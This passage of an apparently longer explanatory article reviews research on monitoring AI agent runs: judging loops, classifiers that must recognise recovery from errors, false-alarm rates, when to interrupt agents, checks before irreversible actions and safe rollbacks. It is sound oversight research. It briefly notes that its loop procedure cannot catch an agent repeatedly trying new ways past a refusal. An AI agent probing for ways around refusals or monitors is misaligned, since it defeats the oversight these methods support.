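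A revert made as an experiment, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro removed a working fix in the Astropy run and then found a second bug, would lower the score. A run that explores, edits and tests has a coherence of 1. If the agent then restores the file, explores again, makes another edit and tests it, coherence falls to 4/6. That drop lowers the tier score by about 8 points, enough to turn some Ideal runs into Solid ones, though a run that started at 60 would stay well above the Lucky cutoff. The extra steps may also fall outside the reference. *ProCAP*'s rules handle this case better because they don't count a controlled, reversible change as a loss if it has an established purpose.

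Sahoo and colleagues still have good reasons to look beyond the test result. In one run, GPT-4.1 fixed a Django bug with a one-line change, and the tests passed at step 43. The agent then explored for 57 more steps, often reading the same directories. The run used 2.62 million tokens, compared with an average of about 857,000 for brute-force passes. Repeated trial and error is also riskier when tests are expensive or actions can't be undone.

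The strongest example is a task that produced 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. It comes from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. Two of the passing runs contained no edit to the library's source code, so either the log missed an edit or the tests passed with the bug still there. A GPT-4o run on the same task found the faulty line, fixed it and added a test. A simple pass rate would count all three runs as equal successes.

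The researchers present their score as a supplement to testing and human review. They tested it only on finished OpenHands runs from SWE-bench Verified, and other agents may need new labeling rules. The models ranked in the same order on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved, so easier tasks don't seem to explain the ranking. The choice of reference runs matters more. When the researchers rebuilt each reference without runs by the model they were scoring, the overall Lucky rate was 8.3 percent. The method also needs several successful runs of the same task, which an overseer usually won't have for a new job.

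### A procedure for judging repetition

An overseer can judge a suspected loop from the log by comparing inputs, states and results.

1. **Check that there is more than one action.** A single command that takes an hour isn't a loop, and neither is a long run of zeros in a valid answer.
2. **Compare the inputs.** Look at the tool and its complete arguments, ignoring differences such as extra spaces. The same edit to thirty different files may be ordinary batch work. New wording in the agent's reasoning doesn't count as a new input.
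3. **Compare the state before each call.** If the agent has changed something the call depends on, such as the code that a test reads, the repeated call is a new check. If the agent has returned to an earlier state, see what it does next. In the bug fix, it restores the file and writes a different edit. Making the failed second edit again would suggest a loop.
4. **Compare the results.** Ignore timestamps, and look for a new cause of failure or a measure that has moved. Compare each result with all the earlier ones, since an agent may alternate between the same two errors.
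5. **If nothing has changed, look for a temporary cause.** A time-out, a request limit or an unfinished job can justify another attempt after a pause. Three attempts is a reasonable starting limit for errors, but a slow job needs a time limit based on how long it normally takes.
6. **Otherwise, treat the repetition as a loop.** This includes repeating a call that has already succeeded when nothing requires it again.

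The procedure judges whether repetition is useful, not whether it is allowed, so it won't catch an agent that tries a new way past a refusal each time. Here is how it applies to some of the cases above:

| Repeated action | Input | Relevant state | Result | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at steps 4 and 6 | Same | Code changed | 9 pass, then 5 | Useful check |
| Tests at steps 9 and 10 | Same | Same code | Time-out, then 10 pass | Useful retry |
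| Status checks on a slow job | Same | Job still running | Percentage rises | Reasonable wait |
| Headers added to many files | Different files | Each file lacks a header | A new header each time | Batch work |
| Shopping-cart call after success | Same | Quantity already correct | Nothing new | Loop |

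## Training and testing classifiers on runs that recover

A developer builds a trajectory classifier by labeling a set of runs and training a model to label new ones, instead of writing rules by hand. If the labels mark every error as permanent, or the training runs never include a corrected error, the classifier can't learn that an agent may recover from an error.

### Labels that stop at the first error

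Many of these labeling habits come from process reward models, which score each step of a solution, usually in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues labeled steps only up to the first mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was once enough because older models wrote short solutions and didn't check their own work, so everything after a mistake was probably wrong. Newer reasoning models write long solutions and often fix their mistakes or try another method. Several benchmarks listed in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, have the same limitation as the labels because they test only whether a model can find the first wrong step.

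Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the solver made a mistake and then corrected it. The table shows how often three existing process reward models judged the solutions correct.

| Model | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
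| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The researchers then wrote labeling rules similar to those Fan and colleagues used for agents, so a step that fixes a mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. OpenAI's o1 applied the rules, and human checkers accepted 96.3 percent of its labels, compared with 66.8 percent of GPT-4o's.

A model trained on 1.7 million examples labeled this way recognized 81 percent of the correct steps in a separate test. Skywork's model recognized only 35 percent, so a monitor built on it would reject about two thirds of good steps. When choosing among 64 candidate answers to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, the new model was right 81.6 percent of the time and the next best model was right 77.8 percent of the time.

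Some of this gain may come from having more labels. In versions trained on a smaller set, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 79.2 to 78.0 percent when the researchers cut each training solution off at its first error. It returned to 79.2 percent when they added enough truncated solutions to equalize the number of labels. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the full labels still led by 23.3 to 16.7 percent, but that is a difference of only two problems. The comparison covered only the choice of final answers. A monitor also has to score the steps after a correction, and the researchers didn't report how the truncated labels affected that.

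Automatic labeling can make the opposite mistake. In one common method, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. A wrong step can therefore pass because the model corrects it later. For example, the second edit in the bug fix could count as correct even though it broke half the tests. The labels also depend on which model completes the solution. Two models gave the same label to only 79 percent of steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions.

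### How TrajAD builds its two classes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, applied first-error labels to agents. Their classifier reads a run, decides whether it is normal or anomalous, and names the first wrong step if there is one. The normal class consists of expert runs from 13 kinds of task, including coding, web navigation and simulated household work. The researchers made the anomalous class by changing these runs in three ways, in roughly equal numbers:

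| Fault | Change to the expert run |
|---|---|
| Task failure | Put flawed reasoning into one step, or made the action call the wrong tool or use invalid arguments |
| Inefficiency | Inserted a loop or detour that left the outcome unchanged |
| Unwarranted continuation | Made the task impossible, or announced that it was finished, and had the agent carry on |

A language model then wrote the rest of each run, with instructions to stay consistent with the inserted fault. If the fault was a reasoning error, for example, the agent kept following the faulty reasoning. Since the researchers had chosen the faulty step, they didn't need anyone to label it.

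The dataset began with 37,625 expert runs. Filtering for sound reasoning left 34,436, which yielded 31,742 usable faulty versions. Pairing each faulty version with its original run gave 63,484 samples. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the fault category in 96.2 percent and the faulty step in 94.5 percent.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on this data and held back 10 percent of the samples for testing. The table compares the resulting model with models that were not trained on the data. F1 is averaged over the two classes.

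| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |

To get credit for locating an error, a model had to give the exact step number and a description that loosely matched the reference. The researchers added the description requirement because models could score about 71.5 percent on the step number alone, often by guessing.

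The classifier learned something from training that larger size alone didn't provide, and much of it carried over to a new kind of task. A version trained without any household tasks reached an F1 of 83.1 percent on them, almost the same as the 83.8 percent of a version trained with them, but it located fewer errors (38.3 versus 52.5 percent). However, the same procedure inserted the faults in every domain. A language model also wrote the end of every faulty run, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize that model's writing.

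### Why a recovered run fits neither class

The bug fix contains an error, a correction and a success. TrajAD's normal class has few runs with this sequence, because the researchers kept only expert runs with sound reasoning throughout. The task-failure examples contain errors, but the later steps build on them.

The inefficiency examples come closest, since they reach the right result and include moves from one state to another and back. The second edit and the restore look just like such a move. TrajAD also defines a run as inefficient if a shorter one would have had the same outcome, and the bug fix would have been shorter without steps 5 to 7. By that definition, the run is anomalous from step 5 on, even though the restore was the right response to the damage.

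That label is reasonable for measuring wasted effort, but the researchers intend TrajAD to interrupt live runs. It checks the run at fixed intervals, and if it finds an anomaly, the system rolls back to just before the faulty step. Suppose it checks the bug fix after step 10, when all ten tests pass, and flags step 5 as faulty. The rollback would undo the working third edit and return the agent to a version that passes nine tests. The researchers didn't test recovered runs separately, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

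### Trajectory Guard

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains its model on 5,752 runs, all of them good, so training needs no error labels. The model learns to match each task with its run, and to compress a sequence of steps and rebuild it. A run should stand out if it doesn't suit its task or if the model can't rebuild it well.

For the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs, such as closing a music app halfway through a music search. On 836 of these altered runs and 1,000 untouched ones, Trajectory Guard had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91, which works out to about 50 false alarms on the untouched runs. Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per run, while the fastest language model judge took 557.

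Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark, where it caught 86 percent, and on 184 logs of failures by groups of agents, where it caught 92 percent. Neither collection contains normal runs, so a program that flagged everything would have caught 100 percent. These results can't show how the classifier treats an agent that makes a mistake and recovers.

There are two reasons to expect false alarms on runs that recover. First, each run in Advani's training data is a list of commands or tool calls. If the list omits their results, the retry at step 10 of the bug fix looks like an unexplained duplicate. Second, Trajectory Guard does worse on long runs, with an F1 of 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. Advani attributes this to valid sequences being too long for the model to compress well, and recovery makes runs longer.

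### False alarms when most runs succeed

Flagging errors is a poor way to find failures if successful runs often contain errors too. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 900, and that errors appear in all the failed runs and in 71 percent of the successful ones, in line with the terminal agents that Zhao and colleagues studied. A classifier that flags every run containing an error, and no others, will catch all 100 failures but also flag 639 successes. Its precision is 100/739, or 13.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for picking runs at random.

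The same classifier looks much better on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures:

| Share of runs that fail | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 355 | 58.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 639 | 13.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 703 | 1.4% |

This classifier already finds every error, so more accurate error detection wouldn't help. It needs to recognize when a run has recovered from an error. If it cleared nine in ten of the successful runs with errors, false alarms would fall from 639 to 64 and precision would rise to 61 percent.

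Even a classifier built to detect failure directly can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built one that measures how far an agent's internal activity departs from that of successful runs. When it is set to flag 10 percent of good runs, its precision is 25 percent if 5 percent of runs fail, and 6 percent if 1 percent do. They recommend using such a classifier to rank runs for human review.

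### Hard tasks cause both backtracking and failure

Even a classifier that predicts failure well may only have learned to recognize hard tasks, on which agents both backtrack more and fail more. In this invented example, backtracking makes no difference to the outcome of any task:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with backtracking | 2 of 20 fail | 40 of 80 fail | 42 of 100 fail |
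| Runs without backtracking | 8 of 80 fail | 10 of 20 fail | 18 of 100 fail |

Within each kind of task, runs fail at the same rate with or without backtracking, but when the tasks are combined, runs with backtracking fail more than twice as often.

The length of real runs follows a similar pattern. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the task set. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked whether task difficulty explained this by analyzing 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent, and every agent took more steps on harder tasks.

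They then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Here the relationship reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63 percent of these tasks.

This doesn't mean that taking more steps helps an agent succeed. Comparing runs on the same task controls for difficulty but not for differences between agents, and stronger agents may take more steps because they read and test more. Separating these explanations would require repeated runs by the same agent on the same task, but each agent attempted each task only once.

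An agent's actions may be more informative than the number of steps it takes. On one Astropy task, two agents each took 32 steps. One read the code first, made several failed edits and eventually passed a test. The other started editing at once and never got out of a cycle of edits and errors. Across the 19 agents, those that began editing later solved more tasks. But reversals can also do harm. On a Django task that none of the agents solved, one of the best agents abandoned a correct fix partway through.

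### Testing with pairs that share an error

The fairest test of whether a classifier recognizes recovery uses pairs of runs with the same task, agent and error, where only one run recovers. In the bug-fix example, the agent in the run that doesn't recover would take the same steps 1 to 6, then keep patching the broken file and submit it with tests still failing. The classifier passes if it rates that run as more likely to have failed. A classifier that looks only for the first error would do no better than guessing, which gets half the pairs right, because the runs are identical up to that point. Counting steps doesn't help either if the runs are about equally long.

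Researchers can create these pairs by restarting an agent just after an error. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 test cases that provides such starting points for agents operating a desktop computer. The errors come from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents. Experts found the step that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The software restores a saved machine state, replays the run through the error and up to five steps beyond it, and then lets an agent take over. In one case, the agent saves a report to the home folder when the user asked for it on the desktop.

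The researchers recorded whether each agent noticed the error as soon as it took over, and whether it finished the task. The table gives results for takeovers one and five steps after the error.

| Agent | Noticed the error | Finished, one step after | Finished, five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3% | 30.3% | 19.0% |
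| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| RoTS-32B (trained by Bu and colleagues to recover) | 58.8% | 41.8% | 33.2% |

GPT 5.1 detected errors about as often alone as when Jedi-7B carried out the clicks, but it finished far more tasks with Jedi-7B. A classifier that treats an agent's remark about a mistake as proof of recovery would therefore often be wrong. Completion rates also varied by type of error, averaging 45 percent after a typing error but only 13 percent after an agent worked on the wrong file, cell range or other target.

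GUI-RobustEval tests agents, so a developer would have to add the classifier test. One way is to run the same agent several times from each starting point and keep the cases with both outcomes. If the agent has a chance p of recovering and makes k independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one of each outcome is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the chance of recovery is one in three, three attempts will include both a recovery and a failure two thirds of the time. If the chance is one in ten, it takes about ten attempts to reach the same probability.

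The takeover has to come while recovery is still possible, or neither run in the pair can recover. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes restarting 47 failed coding runs from many points to find when the chance of success was lost. At the median, the decisive step came 28 percent of the way through the run.

All versions of a run should also go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a classifier could recognize a test run because it was trained on another version of it.

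### Natural errors, simple baselines and separate results by model

Inserted errors are easy to create and label, but success on them doesn't reliably predict success on natural ones. In *World Models in Words* (2026), a model trained to recognize physically consistent reasoning was right on 79 percent of inserted errors and 71 percent of natural ones. *DataTrace* (2026), which tested agents that trace faults in data systems, found the reverse for its strongest model, GPT-5, which identified the cause of 43 percent of inserted faults and 70 percent of natural ones. The natural sample had only ten incidents, and its faults differed in kind from the inserted ones. Since performance on natural errors can be either better or worse, a developer can't estimate it by lowering the score on inserted errors by a fixed amount.

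Training on natural errors may help as well. When Bu and colleagues trained agents on examples of reflection, replacing reflections on human mistakes with reflections on agents' own mistakes raised the share of tasks finished after an error from 11.5 to 19.5 percent. Classifiers might respond differently than agents. *ParaRecover* (2026) combines real errors with 14 types of inserted errors. Its harder level includes errors that go unnoticed for several rounds, and a test of recovery needs such errors.

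A classifier should also beat rules that don't use the run's content. Naagarajan and Streif tested detectors on simulated customer-service runs. Counting steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.670 for a detector that looked for repeated cycles. A rule that always named the last step as the error was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on three sets of failures. Most of the agents in those sets had given up, and the labels placed the error at the point where they did. The rule did little better than chance on failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm.

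Results should be reported separately for each model, since models differ in how much they backtrack even when they solve similar shares of tasks. A classifier trained on runs from several models could learn to identify the model and rely on its usual failure rate. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found, across 143,209 runs, that agents with nearly the same results could work in consistently different ways. The share of correct steps can also be misleading. Fan and colleagues found that the least successful of their five models had a relatively high share because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

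A detector's performance can depend on which model the agent is talking to. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that compares the text of a run with the text of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a different model did, although the agent's settings hadn't changed.

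## Deciding when to step in and when to wait

When a monitor detects an error, it can interrupt the agent or let it continue. Interrupting may stop an agent that was about to repair the error on its own, as at step 6 of the bug fix. Waiting is also risky because some errors soon become impractical or impossible to repair.

### How much time there is to act

Zhao and colleagues studied this timing in 1,794 runs by agents that work through a command line. The runs covered 89 tasks, seven models and three agent programs, and 1,184 of them failed. Two people independently reviewed every failed run, starting from labels drafted by a language model, and marked three times:

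| Time | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error, which eventually caused the failure | 7 |
| Loss of recoverability, after which the agent never got back on course | 12 |
| First visible sign of the error | 16 |

At step 2 of one run, the agent tried to move into a code repository's folder. The command failed without any message, so the agent started building a website in the wrong folder. By step 6 it was committed to using that folder, but no error message appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished site to the repository.

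The second time in the table shows when agents stopped recovering, but outside help might still have worked after that. In the website run, someone could have moved the files to the right folder at step 7.

Agents usually had little time to correct a decisive error. The median gap between the error and the point when the run could no longer be recovered was one step, although the table's medians for these two events are five steps apart. There was no gap in 39 percent of failed runs, and a gap of at least three steps in 44 percent.

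The researchers also tested whether a monitor could catch failures during a run. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginnings of runs, 2,659 in all, taken from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, and asked whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. The monitor's alarms were right 82 percent of the time, but it missed most failures. Its recall was 18.2 percent when it knew only the task's name and 28.8 percent when it also knew the main requirements. The median lead time was zero, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7 percent of failures before the point of no return.

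Access to the requirements helped most with errors that can be detected only by checking against them. Recall rose from 3 to 22 percent for ignored requirements, but only from 38 to 42 percent for problems with the environment, which usually show up in the agent's behaviour. A monitor should therefore have the user's full instructions as well as the log.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent may keep trying, but a five-step limit would be too strict because it could cut off almost half of the recoveries that would have succeeded. Failed attempts are longer partly because an agent stops repairing when it succeeds but may otherwise continue until it gives up or runs out of budget.

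How an agent reacts to error messages may be a better guide to when to step in than the length of the repair. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, at 74 and 72 percent. But agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92 percent of successful runs and only 37 percent of failed ones. A long repair is more worrying if the agent is ignoring new errors.

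The models in this study date from 2025, and each combination of model and agent program solved only 19 to 45 percent of the tasks. Newer agents may make their decisive errors later or repair more of them.

### How often agents recover without help

Duan and colleagues collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in a dataset called ReInBench and checked whether the agents corrected them unaided.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
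|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Corrected without help | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery, in steps | 78 | 48 |

The type of task may not explain the whole difference. The Web runs used a different agent and model. Their logs also had no screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm some recoveries. Models also differed on the desktop tasks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6 percent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9 percent.

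Agents completed 60.0 percent of the tasks on which they corrected every error, 18.0 percent when they corrected only some, and 20.6 percent when they corrected none. Partial recovery may help more than this comparison suggests, because the partial group probably includes more hard tasks. A run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, while runs in the other groups may contain only one. The figures are still good reason for a monitor to track each error separately and not to clear a run because the agent has fixed one.

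The researchers then built ReCoF, which predicts whether an agent will recover from an error without help. Its input is the task and up to five steps ending at the error. It combines models trained on past recoveries with a language model's assessment, and accounts for which model the agent uses. In the table, precision is the share of non-recovery predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of actual non-recoveries that ReCoF predicted.

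| Agent's model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.6% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.2% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.1% | 58.9% |

ReCoF's F1, averaged over recoveries and non-recoveries, was 73 to 74 percent for each model, compared with 62 to 73 percent for the best competing method. The test set contained only 238 errors, all from desktop tasks, and ReCoF was given the location of each error. In a live run, another tool would first have to find the error, which Zhao and colleagues' monitor usually failed to do in time. Duan and colleagues didn't carry out any interventions, so their results don't show that helping agents when ReCoF predicts they won't recover would lead to more completed tasks.

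### A rule for interrupting

These recovery rates can inform a simple rule. Let q be the chance that the agent won't recover, L the loss if it doesn't, and C the cost of interrupting it. Waiting has an expected loss of q × L. If an interruption always fixes the problem, its only cost is C. It is therefore worth stepping in when

q × L > C

or, equivalently, when the loss is more than 1/q times the cost of interrupting. The last two rows of the table combine ReCoF's precision and recall with Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall recovery rate.

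| Error | Chance of no recovery | Step in if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Web task | 67.2% | 1.5 times the cost |
| Desktop task, all models | 45.2% | 2.2 times the cost |
| Desktop task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.1% | 2.9 times the cost |
| The same, if ReCoF predicts no recovery | about 72% | 1.4 times the cost |
| The same, if ReCoF predicts recovery | about 17.5% | 5.7 times the cost |

Suppose an interruption takes five minutes of a reviewer's time, and fixing an uncorrected error later takes ten. At that ratio, the reviewer should step in on a Web task but wait on a desktop task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reviewer should step in only if ReCoF predicts no recovery. The prediction changes the reviewer's decision for this model only when fixing the error would take between 1.4 and 5.7 times as long as the interruption.

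The reviewer can also wait briefly and decide again. Of 100 errors on desktop tasks, agents eventually correct about 55, at least half of them within two steps. After two steps, at most 73 errors remain, and agents will never correct 45 of those. The chance that the agent won't correct a remaining error is therefore at least 62 percent, up from 45 percent at the start, and stepping in is worthwhile if the loss from an uncorrected error is more than about 1.6 times the loss from interrupting. In the ten-minute example, the reviewer should wait two steps and then interrupt if the error remains.

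In 17 percent of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent lost its chance to recover within one or two steps of the decisive error, so a two-step wait would have left no time to recover. Interrupting sooner is better if the loss grows quickly.

### Checks before irreversible actions

Average recovery rates don't apply to a payment or a deleted database without a backup. No later step can reverse the action, so q is effectively 1, and an interruption afterwards can only prevent further damage. The decision has to come before the action. A check is worth its cost if

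(chance that the action is wrong) × (loss if it is wrong) > (cost of the check)

assuming that the check catches the mistake. Suppose a check takes one minute, and 1 percent of both file edits and database deletions are wrong. If a bad edit takes ten minutes to repair, the expected loss is 0.1 minutes, so checking every edit isn't worthwhile. If a wrongly deleted database takes 100 hours to rebuild, the expected loss from each deletion is 60 minutes, so each one deserves a check.

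The software has to hold a proposed action until the check is finished. A monitor that reads only completed steps would flag a deletion after it had happened, however accurate its alarms were.

*AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that compares each action with the user's goal, applying the strictest threshold to destructive actions and the loosest to gathering information. A language model confirms suspected problems with high-risk actions. The system also averages recent scores so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger an interruption. Averaging makes sense when an agent is reading files, but a payment needs its own check because that single step can do all the damage.

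### When interruptions make things worse

The rule for interrupting assumed that interruptions always work. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm interruptions can do. They trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. If the predicted chance of failure was above 60 percent, the software either undid the agent's last action or left it in place and added a warning. The table shows the share of tasks agents completed on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

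| Tasks | Agent's model | No intervention | Undo last action | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |

Inaccurate predictions don't explain the drop for MiniMax-M2.1. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94 overall and 0.90 for that model. But an interruption can also derail a run that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, the success rate changes by

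p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention therefore helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on ALFWorld with 50 tasks, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so interventions would help only if more than 82 percent of runs failed. About 89 percent failed, and the success rate rose slightly.

If this kind of intervention had the same effects on the errors in ReInBench, it would be a poor choice there. The chance of no recovery was 45 percent on desktop tasks and 67 percent on Web tasks, both below the 82 percent threshold. Even when ReCoF flagged recovery as unlikely, the chance of no recovery would usually be below the threshold.

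On HotPotQA, the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. A single undo could make it abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps and running a trial of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. But 50 tasks may be too few when most runs fail. At ALFWorld's success rate of about 11 percent, only five or six runs would succeed without help, which is not enough to reliably estimate how often intervening ruins a run that would have succeeded.

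Better predictions would also have helped only a little. If the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the success rate on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but this works only if the agent can safely repeat the task.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict an agent's chance of success if it continues alone and its chance if the system steps in. The system steps in with a refresh, which shows the agent the current state of its surroundings. To get training data, they made agents' observations outdated or missing on ALFWorld tasks, then continued each run from the same point with and without a refresh.

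In its simplest form, the score is the predicted gain in the chance of success from intervening. Multiplying this gain by the task's value gives an amount to compare with the burden of interrupting. This extends the earlier rule to interventions that may fail or do harm. The system can also wait and reconsider at a later step.

Across 300 test runs, success rose from 70.33 to 73.33 percent, or nine more successful runs. Seven of the nine came from the 75 runs in which the agent saw an observation from two actions earlier. The system never interrupted a run in which the observations were correct. The researchers introduced all the errors themselves, and a refresh directly addresses that kind of error, so the gain might be smaller for an agent that misunderstood its task.

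### Blocked steps and live messages

Liu and colleagues used their Graphectory graphs to interrupt SWE-agent during live runs. When the agent skipped a phase of the work or repeated a cycle of actions, the software replaced the latest step in the agent's history with a message explaining the problem. When the agent stayed too long in one phase, the software kept the step and added advice, because no single step was clearly to blame and the history might help the agent choose what to do next.

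The researchers tried this on 86 tasks where the agent's problems had persisted in at least two of three repeated runs.

| Model | Tasks | Solved without messages | Solved with messages | Average steps, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 |
| Devstral | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 |

The gains amount to about ten more solved tasks, and the comparison is biased towards the messages because, without them, a task counted as solved only if the agent solved it in every repeated run that showed the problem. The shorter runs are stronger evidence that the messages broke up loops.

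The sample contained only tasks where agents kept getting into trouble, so the experiment doesn't show how often the messages would disrupt runs that were going well. In the bug fix, the repeated test command at step 10 forms a loop in the graph. If the software treated this loop as an unproductive cycle, it would remove the test result that confirms the fix. Removing a step from the agent's history also doesn't necessarily undo what the command did.

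### Guidance based on a diagnosis

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives advice only after diagnosing a specific failure. It examines the current action and the last five steps. If the action is invalid, it prompts the agent for a valid one. If the agent is stuck or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, the system retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures and uses them to write guidance. It then monitors the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

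To measure the effect, the researchers copied 200 runs at the point where Sentry would give guidance and continued each one once with the guidance and once without. The agents recovered in 60.5 percent of the runs with guidance and 33.5 percent of those without. In 66 pairs, only the guided agent recovered, and in 12 pairs only the unguided one did. The final score was better with guidance in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and tied in 101.

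The same formula applies to these numbers. Of the 133 agents that failed to recover without guidance, 66 recovered with it, so r is about 50 percent. Of the 67 that recovered without guidance, 12 failed to recover with it, so d is about 18 percent. Guidance like this increases recoveries if the chance of failing to recover without it is above 27 percent, a much lower threshold than the 82 percent in the ALFWorld trial. The comparison is rough because Ji and colleagues measured recovery from a single error, while Vasudev and colleagues measured success on the whole task. Sentry also judged the recoveries itself, although people agreed with its judgments 81.8 percent of the time.

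On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the system improved results only when it checked whether the agent needed help before stepping in. The average reward was 0.170 for the unassisted agent, 0.468 with the full system, and 0.136 with the check removed.

One WebShop run shows how a fixed rule about progress can do damage. An agent had correctly selected a product's options, but the page looked the same afterwards. A competing monitor treated the unchanged page as a lack of progress and issued a warning. The agent then left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them.

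More detailed advice can help one model and hurt another. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written for the situation, success rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent for Qwen-3-8B but fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent for MiniMax-M2.1. Sentry was tested with only two models, so a developer should test its guidance with the model that will receive it.

### Rollbacks that break later work

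Rolling a run back to an earlier state may remove results that later work depends on. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. One subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and another picks a time and sends invitations. The assistant then discovers that the calendar data was out of date. The software can restore and rerun the first subtask, but the invitations have already gone out, and the time in them may not be on the new list.

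DART rolls back a subtask only if it can identify which one failed and find a saved point that meets two conditions. The rollback must not remove output that later completed work has used, and it must not cross an action that the developer has marked as irreversible. If no saved point qualifies, DART reruns the whole task.

In tests on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks where earlier work had to survive the rollback, returning to the start of the failed subtask never succeeded. DART succeeded every time by returning to a later saved point. In the scheduling cases, it repeated one action, compared with 29 for a complete rerun.

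In a review of 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. Seven of the blocked rollbacks would have gone back past an action that can't be undone, and the other five would have undermined later work. None of the 35 allowed rollbacks was unsafe, but with a sample this small, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks could be as high as about 8 percent.

DART requires people to define in advance where each subtask begins and ends and which effects are reversible. It also reacts only to failures that produce a visible signal, such as an error message or a time-out, so it wouldn't have reacted to the website in the wrong folder until step 23.

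Rerunning the whole task isn't always safe either, since the assistant could send a second set of invitations. Wang and colleagues note that agents restored from a checkpoint can repeat completed actions, including payments. Before any restart, the software needs a list of the task's outside effects so it can avoid repeating them.

### Alarms without an effective response

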